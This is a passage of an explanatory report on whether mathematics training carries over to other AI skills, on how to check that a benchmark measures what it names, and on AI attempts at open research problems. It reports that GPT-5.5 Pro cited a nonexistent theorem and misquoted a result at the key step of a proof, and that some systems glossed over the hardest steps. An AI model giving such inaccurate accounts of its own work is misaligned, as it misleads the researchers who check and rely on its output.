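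Some of the apparent transfer in this experiment is probably not transfer of reasoning. After mathematics training, the model's score on the science test rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, but guessing among the four options for each question would earn about 25%. The model may have become better at finishing with a readable answer without learning to reason about science.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to rule out this kind of effect. They continued each training run until the scores stopped rising, and repeated the experiment with a much larger model that was better at following instructions. The pattern was similar. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects, but logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and reading tables improved substantially only when the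 model was trained on those tasks. Training on other subjects raised scores on the easier mathematics and programming tests far more than on the harder ones.

Training on mathematics can also make a model worse at other tasks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its average score on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. A copy trained on ordinary mathematics problems instead did better on one of the tests (from 70.1% to 82.0%) but much worse on the other (from 64.8% to 39.2%). Training on both kinds of mathematics together lowered the average only to 64.2%, so the large drop after Countdown training was probably due more to the narrowness of the training than to its subject.

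Training the base model on ordinary mathematics problems didn't help it with Countdown, which is also a mathematical task. Its Countdown score fell from 1.05% to 0.04%, while its score on the 500 MATH problems rose by almost 20 points. The model often broke the game's rule that every number must be used exactly once.

Training on harder mathematics problems can do more damage to other abilities. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept mainly the difficult problems in the training set, the model scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the full set. But its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. A lab that wants an impressive AIME score might reasonably make that trade, and nobody could tell from the AIME score that the model had become worse at programming.

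The order of training matters too. A model that Yang and colleagues trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test. After further training on mathematics, its score fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. Training on mathematics first and then science produced a score of 40.8%, slightly better than training on science alone.

### The same training, different models

Which abilities improve with mathematics training depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

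| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

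Qwen got better at questions about planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, so it had less to carry over, but that can't explain why these two scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. Mathematics training can also affect behaviour unrelated to mathematics, as Qwen's lower score for refusing harmful requests shows.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute such results to the strategies a model chooses. A model can usually approach a problem in several ways, and reinforcement learning makes it favour those that earned rewards in training. Its performance on another task improves if the same strategies work there, and declines if the task needs a strategy that the model now rarely tries. The same training can therefore affect two models differently if they initially favour different strategies.

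To check this, they had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before its mathematics training and 16 times after, and used a language model to sort the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, it fell from three to one. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the original model's 16, though the original might have produced it with more attempts.

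Using a narrower range of strategies can improve a model's first attempt but limit how many problems it solves over many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.7% to 33.5% after training. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the original model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 25. The difference is only two problems, but it suggests that the training mostly made Qwen more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally.

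The result was different on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen could rarely solve. Mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This is some of the best direct evidence that mathematics training can improve planning, but the effect is modest. The trained model still failed about nine times out of ten, and Gemma's single-attempt success rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

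### Predicting other scores and producing them

A mathematics score is a good guide to a model's general ability when the models compared were released years apart. It is less reliable for predicting which of two current models will do better at something else, and it can be badly misleading for a model specialised in mathematics.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Guru, on six subjects and tested it against Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics.

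| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Guru |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 47.5% | 34.9% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.7% | 50.6% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.5% | 45.2% |

Zebra puzzles give a list of clues, such as who lives next to whom, and ask for the one arrangement that satisfies them all. They are similar to the wedding problem that GPT-4 failed to solve. Of these two models, the one with the higher AIME score got only 0.5% on zebra puzzles. Guru had an advantage because it had trained on them, and since the test gives partial credit, the other model's score may be so low because many of its answers were in the wrong form. But the comparison shows that a model can do well on the AIME and still do badly on a task that seems to call for similar reasoning.

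Mathematics scores predict other scores as well as they do largely because labs that sell general assistants don't usually train them this narrowly. If a lab put all its effort into mathematics for a year, its mathematics score would rise but would no longer predict its other scores well.

In most of these experiments, training on mathematics improved other abilities only weakly and unevenly. It often helped with programming and sometimes with questions about planning, but where researchers also tested direct training on the other subject, it usually worked several times better. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but added little to them.

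All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and at most tens of thousands of mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, but the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. Burnham considers it entirely possible that the leading systems have become capable enough that reinforcement learning improves all their abilities at once, and only the labs could run the experiment that would settle the question. OpenAI's researchers are betting mainly that their training methods will carry over to other fields, which none of these experiments tested.

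## How can one test whether a benchmark measures the capability it names?

A model can score high on the AIME and near zero on zebra puzzles, so it isn't obvious what the AIME measures. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with tests for people, because they can't observe intelligence or openness to experience directly, as they can height. They call such a hidden quality a construct, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct its makers say it measures.

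A precise score can still lack validity. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, separates two ways of generalising from a score. One is to more questions of the same kind, and a longer test improves this estimate. The other is to different wordings, other kinds of task and real work, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help with this. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores are very stable and the models trained on that site come first every time, but the ranking shows which models memorised the site.

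Four kinds of evidence are especially useful for checking validity. Here is what they would mean for a test of mathematical reasoning:

- Content validity: the questions cover the whole ability. A test made up only of arithmetic word problems leaves out geometry and proof. Experts judge this by reading the questions.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. Models that do well on GSM8K should tend to do well on MATH.
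- Discriminant validity: scores agree less with tests of different abilities. GSM8K scores should follow MATH scores more closely than they follow scores on a test of common sense.
- Criterion validity: scores agree with something outside the test that people care about. This can be a present standard, such as experts' marks for the same work, or a later outcome, such as how much a coding assistant helps its users.

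Scores on two tests of the same capability should agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other capabilities, a requirement that is easy to forget. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath. If models' scores on these two tests agreed no better than their scores on MATH and a history quiz, there would be no reason to speak of a mathematical ability. The tests might just measure how good a model is at benchmarks.

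### What benchmark makers leave out

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how much of this evidence benchmark makers provide. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, of which 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of these. People read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each article, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

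Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

Another 27.0% used questions because they were easy to get, and here the review mentions the AIME. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses the exam has the same easy numbers, so its scores wouldn't predict how well a model performs with larger ones.

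Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Names the ability and the task, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Mistakes in arithmetic also cost points; its makers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
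| Choose representative questions | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, since people wrote the questions from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret set of questions, and no marker text to help developers keep the test out of training data |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, with results from several runs |
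| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Argue for the benchmark's validity | Compares it with earlier sets of problems, but doesn't discuss how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that its validity becomes questionable when people extend the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". People who inferred planning ability from Q*'s grade-school mathematics extended the claim even further.

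The review has limits. Two experts independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that labs release without peer review, including some that labs feature most prominently. Finally, it recorded only what the articles report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, or invalid despite a good argument.

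### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns, who also worked on the review, wanted to put numbers on validity. Psychologists usually do this with factor analysis, whose basic equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on many tests, and f is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities, or latent factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. If MATH and FrontierMath both had high loadings on one ability and a history quiz had a high loading only on another, the table would show both convergent and discriminant validity.

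Larger language models do better at almost everything, so factor analysis of their scores tends to produce one dominant factor that may reflect little more than size, a problem that doesn't arise with people. Observational scaling laws, an alternative method from computer science, condense the scores into a few components and use them to predict results on other tasks. But this method doesn't account for error specific to one test, so the effect of a badly worded instruction can look like a lack of ability.

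Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches in three steps:

1. Convert each score to a scale that allows for guessing and for the S-shaped way scores rise. Apart from two constants that shift and stretch the scale, the formula is ln((score − g) / (1 − score)), where g is the score from guessing.
2. Let each ability depend on the model's size: ability = w · log(number of parameters) + a remainder that size doesn't explain.
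3. Let each converted score depend on the abilities, through the loadings, plus an error of its own.

For example, guessing earns 50% on a set of yes-or-no questions. A score of 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes ln(0.25 / 0.25) = 0. A score of 90% becomes ln(0.40 / 0.10) ≈ 1.39.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one factor accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The new statistical model found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was associated with simple counting and reading tables, the second with sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third with keeping track of a situation over many steps, which mostly only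 the largest models could do.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, but the results support this less clearly than they seem to. A version of the model with the converted scores but no information about size also produced three main factors, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the conversion in the first step, rather than the information about size, apparently broke up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity and slightly worsened the other four.

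In the second experiment, Kearns hid one of the 19 tasks and estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how performance on it depended on those abilities, and tested how well this relationship predicted the top 20%. Across all 19 tasks, the average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone.

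The new model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. About 70% of that difference came from a single task, on temporal sequences. The hidden tasks, which Kearns describes as "out-of-distribution", came from the same collection as the others and were all multiple choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict performance on a new kind of work. The sample may also contain many redundant models. Ilić and Gignac, who had used the same source earlier, cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones.

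### What a single question measures

A task's total score can hide differences between its questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, therefore works with individual questions. It extends item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The usual version assumes one ability. BenchMIRT allows several, and with two, a common form of the equation is:

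chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, d reflects the question's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ describe how much the question depends on each ability. On an invented question with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and d = 1, only the first ability helps. A model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a model with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 has a 27% chance. Given enough answers from enough models, a program can estimate the θ, a and d values together.

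Ai2 analyzed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks, including MATH, were meant to test general reasoning and ten to test safety, but the analysis did not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which matched reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

Most benchmarks measured what their makers intended, but some did not. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that people usually group with safety benchmarks, depended much more on reasoning. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber. A model can answer incorrectly because of a stereotype about old people or because it mixes up the two characters.

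Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, reached the same conclusion about BBQ by a different method, comparing how 53 models ranked across benchmarks. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, by an average of 0.15. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

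BenchMIRT can also show when questions within a benchmark measure different capabilities. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email, and most of its questions depended on safety. Its questions about copyright, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, depended on it much less. The same analysis could in principle identify which AIME problems depend on planning, but only if its benchmarks included good planning tests.

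The published version of BenchMIRT can't show whether MATH measures anything specifically mathematical, because it puts MATH in the same dimension as GPQA, a science test, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Ai2 also acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. Ten of the 16 benchmarks test safety, so a safety dimension was likely to appear. A plain average score was also slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on questions left out of the analysis.

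### Starting with a theory

Kearns and Ai2 both used a program to find the dimensions and then named them. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should instead define an ability and explain how it relates to other abilities before writing a test.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this in 1955. A nomological network is a set of claims about how an ability relates to other abilities and to things one can measure. "Reasoning" then means whatever occupies a certain place in the network. Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

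1. Draw up the network. List the narrow tasks that make up the ability, with a weight for each, and say which other abilities should go with it and which should not.
2. Write a benchmark for every task. Check that its questions are representative, that it agrees with independent benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any outcome people want to use it for.
3. Define the score for the ability as the weighted average of the task scores, and check whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts.
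4. If it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network and try again.

Freiesleben takes an example network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from decades of test results. In this network, reasoning includes continuing number sequences, drawing logical conclusions, and planning in problems that need a search over several steps. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. By this standard, the AIME alone could not measure reasoning, however good its problems were, because it leaves out most of these tasks.

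The paper is philosophical and reports no new data. Its most debatable step is to start from a theory of human abilities. Kearns considers this misguided because people have no equivalent of contamination or of scaling with size. There is also some evidence against it. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to divide benchmark scores into abilities from the same theory and could not get an acceptable fit.

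Freiesleben anticipates the objection, arguing that people who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they would expect of a person who can reason. That is a good reason to start with the human meaning and the theory, even if researchers later have to revise them.

The fourth step is hard because a result that conflicts with the theory can have several explanations. Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The reasoning test may be bad, the memory test may be bad, or reasoning and memory may not be correlated in language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their makers have only begun to validate them. But if researchers always blame the benchmarks, no result can count against the theory, so they would need to say in advance which results would make them change it.

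### Correlations, theory or causes?

These methods rest on different ideas of what makes a test valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations are not enough, even with a theory about them. For example, shoe size is not a valid reading test for children, however well the two correlate, because reading ability doesn't affect foot size.

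Correlations can also have more than one explanation. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of four tests, two for each of two abilities, on which scores tend to rise together. The two abilities may be separate but related, or one general ability may affect all four tests while each pair also shares something of its own. Both explanations can produce exactly the same correlations, so more data of the same kind would not show which is correct.

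Freiesleben agrees that evidence about causes would be better but thinks Borsboom asks too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower tasks, such as addition. If nothing inside a model corresponds to reasoning, on Borsboom's view no benchmark could measure it, even though people would still find the word useful for predicting what models do.

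A third group of psychologists, including Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, attribute validity to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. On this view, the AIME can be valid for the claim that a model is good at competition mathematics but not for the claim that it plans. This is helpful, though Freiesleben objects that it gives little guidance on what planning is.

Stanford AIMS Lab combines these views by taking Borsboom's causal standard as the definition of validity and recommending every kind of evidence to find out whether a test meets it. It also points out that AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training and see what happens to the scores.

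Knowing why a benchmark score correlates with a capability matters most when labs change how they train their models. If AIME scores correlated with planning ability in past models, that may be enough to guess how well a similar new model plans. But only knowing the cause of the correlation gives some idea of when it will last.

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that general abilities are too poorly defined to measure, and that people should instead test models on the job they want done. Its example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that didn't exist. A court made the airline honour it. No general benchmark would have predicted the chatbot's mistake, but the airline could have tested the chatbot against its own rules. This is good advice for a company choosing a model, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what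 a model can do at jobs that nobody has tested yet.

### Does the AIME measure planning?

For example, one can use five steps to check the claim that the AIME measures planning. Any of them can seriously weaken the claim, but none can prove it alone. The numbers below are invented unless a source is cited.

Testing whether a benchmark measures planning requires a definition of planning. Laying out steps in advance and revising them when they fail counts as planning. Applying a familiar routine one step at a time, even a long one, does not count, because without some such exclusion every difficult task would qualify. With planning defined this way, scores on a planning test should correlate with scores on other planning tests, such as moving blocks or pushing boxes in Sokoban, and less with scores on a test of remembering facts.

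A score is evidence of an ability only if the task requires that ability. Saxon and colleagues illustrate this with a scholar and an answer key, which both get 100% on an exam even though only the scholar understands the subject. To check what the 30 problems require, several mathematicians could sort them independently, without seeing any model's results. They would separate problems that a standard method can solve from those where the solver has to choose between routes, some of which are dead ends.

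Suppose the mathematicians agree that six of the 30 problems need planning. A model that cannot plan could still solve the other 24 and score 80%. Their sorting is only a first estimate, because a problem that requires planning from a person may be routine for a model trained on a thousand similar ones.

**Compare the AIME with other tests.** Imagine that researchers test 40 models, all released within the same six months, and find these correlations:

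| Other test | Correlation with the AIME (invented) |
|---|---|
| Other mathematics tests | 0.9 |
| Planning tests | 0.6 |
| Tests of factual recall | 0.6 |

The AIME's correlation with planning tests is fairly strong, at 0.6, but the last row shows that its correlation with tests of factual recall is just as strong, and nobody would conclude from this that the AIME measures factual recall. The table is good evidence that the AIME measures something mathematical, but it gives no particular reason to call that planning.

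Such a table could arise even if the AIME did not measure planning. Suppose that the AIME, the planning tests and the recall tests all depend on a model's general ability, each with a loading of 0.775, and share nothing else. Any two of them would correlate at 0.775 × 0.775 ≈ 0.6. The other mathematics tests would correlate more strongly with the AIME because they and the AIME also depend on mathematical skill.

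The table doesn't refute the claim either. Chance errors in a test lower its correlations with other tests, and a short planning test has more chance errors than a long recall test. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no chance error. With reliabilities of 0.9 for the AIME, 0.6 for planning and 0.95 for recall, the corrected correlations would be about 0.82 for planning and 0.65 for recall. That would be a reason to write a more reliable planning test and repeat the comparison.

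Desai and colleagues collected scores on 56 benchmarks and used the 48 that gave reliable rankings. They grouped GSM8K and MATH with other tests of reasoning. Models' rankings on one reasoning test often agreed as closely with their rankings on knowledge tests as with their rankings on other reasoning tests.

Desai and colleagues also checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first from one shared ability and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly different abilities, the improvement should have been larger for the mixed pair.

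The method can detect a difference in what two benchmarks measure. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could be hiding a real difference between reasoning and knowledge. Their sample also included only 30 MATH questions.

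Scoring formats can also mislead anyone comparing tests. Researchers found that among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match exactly, and free answers judged by another language model. So the AIME might rank models similarly to a planning test partly because a program marks both by exact match. A careful comparison would use planning tests in several formats.

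The most informative comparison would be between problems within the AIME. If the mathematicians sorted the problems well, scores on the six planning problems should correlate more strongly with scores on planning tests than scores on the other 24 do. With six planning problems per exam, the comparison would need exams from many years, and models may have trained on the older ones.

To test whether AIME measures planning, researchers could train a copy of a model on seating puzzles and box-pushing, with no mathematics, and see whether its AIME score rises. They would need to give a second copy the same amount of training on something that requires no planning, such as history questions, because almost any extra training can raise some models' mathematics scores. If the first copy gained 12 points and the second 11, planning would account for about one point at most, which is too little to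 distinguish from luck on a 30-problem exam. If the first gained 12 and the second 2, and most of the difference came from the six planning problems, the experiment would give good support to the claim that AIME measures planning.

Even then, the puzzles might have taught the model something besides planning, such as writing longer solutions. Stanford AIMS Lab admits that clean interventions are rare. Researchers could also run a perturbation test that adds dead ends to a problem without making the calculation harder. Or they could suppress a model's internal signs of planning, as Anthropic's researchers did with rhymes, and see whether the model then fails mainly on the six problems.

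One test is whether a benchmark score predicts success at a task outside the benchmark. People who care whether a model can plan usually want it to do a practical task, such as rearranging a week's deliveries when a road closes. Before a trial of that task, researchers could use each model's AIME score to record a forecast of its success, then compare the forecasts with the results. They should also make forecasts from a general index of ability, because a more capable model will probably do better at deliveries whatever the AIME measures.

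Suppose the general index accounts for 60% of the variation in the models' success, adding the AIME score raises this to 61%, and adding a box-pushing score instead raises it to 70%. A delivery company choosing between two models with the same general index should then pick the one with the higher box-pushing score, even if its AIME score is lower.

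## What do solved research problems show that test scores do not?

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In 2026, as AI labs and independent evaluators ran out of questions with known answers that were hard for the best models, they began to test models on research mathematics. Models had already solved several problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, but Epoch AI found these successes hard to interpret because it wasn't clear whether the problems mattered to mathematicians or how hard anyone had tried to solve them.

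Research problems usually call for a proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out that a model has to build a complete argument in a specialised field, and that it takes an expert to check it. Unlike a program that marks AIME answers, the expert can reject flawed reasoning. Outsiders may still wonder how a lab chose its problems, how many others its model failed to solve, and how much computation the successes took.

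A lab's use of open problems also reveals something about its aims. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It said in the accompanying text, reposted by Human Progress, that it continued "to evaluate our models on open research problems during development". In May of that year, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October, gives as a further reason that such tests help the company develop tools for mathematics and other sciences more quickly.

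OpenAI's statement that it tests models on research problems is better evidence of what it is working on than a benchmark in a launch announcement, because OpenAI runs these tests while it can still change the model. The tests are direct evidence that research problems guide its work. Outsiders still don't know what OpenAI changes when a model fails, so they can't tell from the statement whether it is working on planning in particular.

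### Ten unpublished proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, is the test outsiders know most about. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes it as a response to AI companies' growing fixation on advanced mathematics as a benchmark. Mathematicians have solved its problems but have not yet published the solutions.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. They did not check how much people had helped the models, and they did not grade the proofs. The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe three stages:

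1. In April, the contributors tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers went on to use. The organisers dropped two others whose answers followed too easily from published work.
2. Around the end of May, the organisers ran four AI systems on their own rented computers. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help.
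3. In June, 30 experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each proof, and the organisers then rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

OpenAI was the only company among the four entrants. It entered GPT-5.5 Pro, a public model, with one prompt for each problem. The prompt contained instructions to write a complete and rigorous proof and not to return without one. The other three were university teams that had written harnesses to call public models through their developers' interfaces.

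| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimated) |

(Errors on OpenAI's servers kept the Zurich system from answering one problem, and software faults also spoiled part of Princeton's run.)

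The systems solved seven of the ten problems between them. The Zurich team's harness solved two that GPT-5.5 Pro could not solve from a single prompt, but it cost 27 times as much. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the single prompt and solved the same five problems. A reader who knows only that "GPT-5.5 Pro" solved a problem therefore doesn't know whether the solution cost $12 or $500.

The organisers excluded every problem that the April models could solve, which made the set harder than a random sample, so the results don't show that GPT-5.5 Pro can solve half of all research problems of this size. The organisers also tested only one part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and concepts at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI can find them.

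### Copied methods and invented theorems

OpenAI has not disclosed in any detail how it trained GPT-5.5 Pro. The model can't have trained on proofs that had never appeared online, but it could have trained on the methods they use. One problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had answered in an earlier paper. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two reused his labels T, B, D and H without citing the paper.

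Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The three systems' success is evidence that they can find and adapt a relevant proof, which is a useful research skill, but not that they could have done Schwartz's original work.

Another problem produced better evidence of originality. The question was whether a certain random process, similar to heat spreading along a noisy rod, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The Zurich system proved that it can't, using a different approach from the contributors'. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

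GPT-5.5 Pro also concluded that there is at most one such pattern, but its proof misquoted a published result at the crucial point, and the referees rejected it. A test that checked only the final answer would have marked the answer correct. On a geometry problem, the same model cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. That paper contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems often detailed the routine steps and glossed over the hardest one.

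The contributors had also recorded how long their own solutions took, which allows a rough comparison with the systems' results.

| Field of the problem | Contributors' time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About 2 weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
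| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The problem that took people longest was not the hardest for the systems, although people spent part of those months on a larger conjecture. OpenAI's Alexander Wei had compared mathematics tests by how long the best humans need for each problem. The evidence here is only five problems, but it suggests that this measure becomes unreliable in research.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

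Three months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its best-known result, a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

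OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the work, though it says little about the model. OpenAI had been training it since 28 August, had not finished, and considered it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to evaluate the new model on all the open ones. The work then went as follows:

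1. OpenAI set up groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
2. It also gave agents some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down even when no outside force acts.
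3. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler proof.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available.
5. After about 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean and checking it.

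The 88 hours are a little misleading, because 10,000 agents working the whole time would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price.

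The success rate is also unclear. There were six open Millennium problems, and OpenAI says it also tried "a few other high-impact problems" and a set of easier ones, without saying how many. It solved one of the six, after concentrating its resources on the one it seemed most likely to solve. That is a sensible way to do research, but outsiders can infer little from it about how the model would do on a famous problem chosen at random.

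The proof is also ambiguous evidence that the model plans. OpenAI's researchers helped decide which problems to abandon, when to share the Euler proof and which ideas to pass between groups. The agents did the mathematics and must have organised a great deal of work among themselves, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem alone. But readers can't tell from OpenAI's account how much the agents, the software that coordinated them and the people who steered them each contributed.

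### Where the method came from

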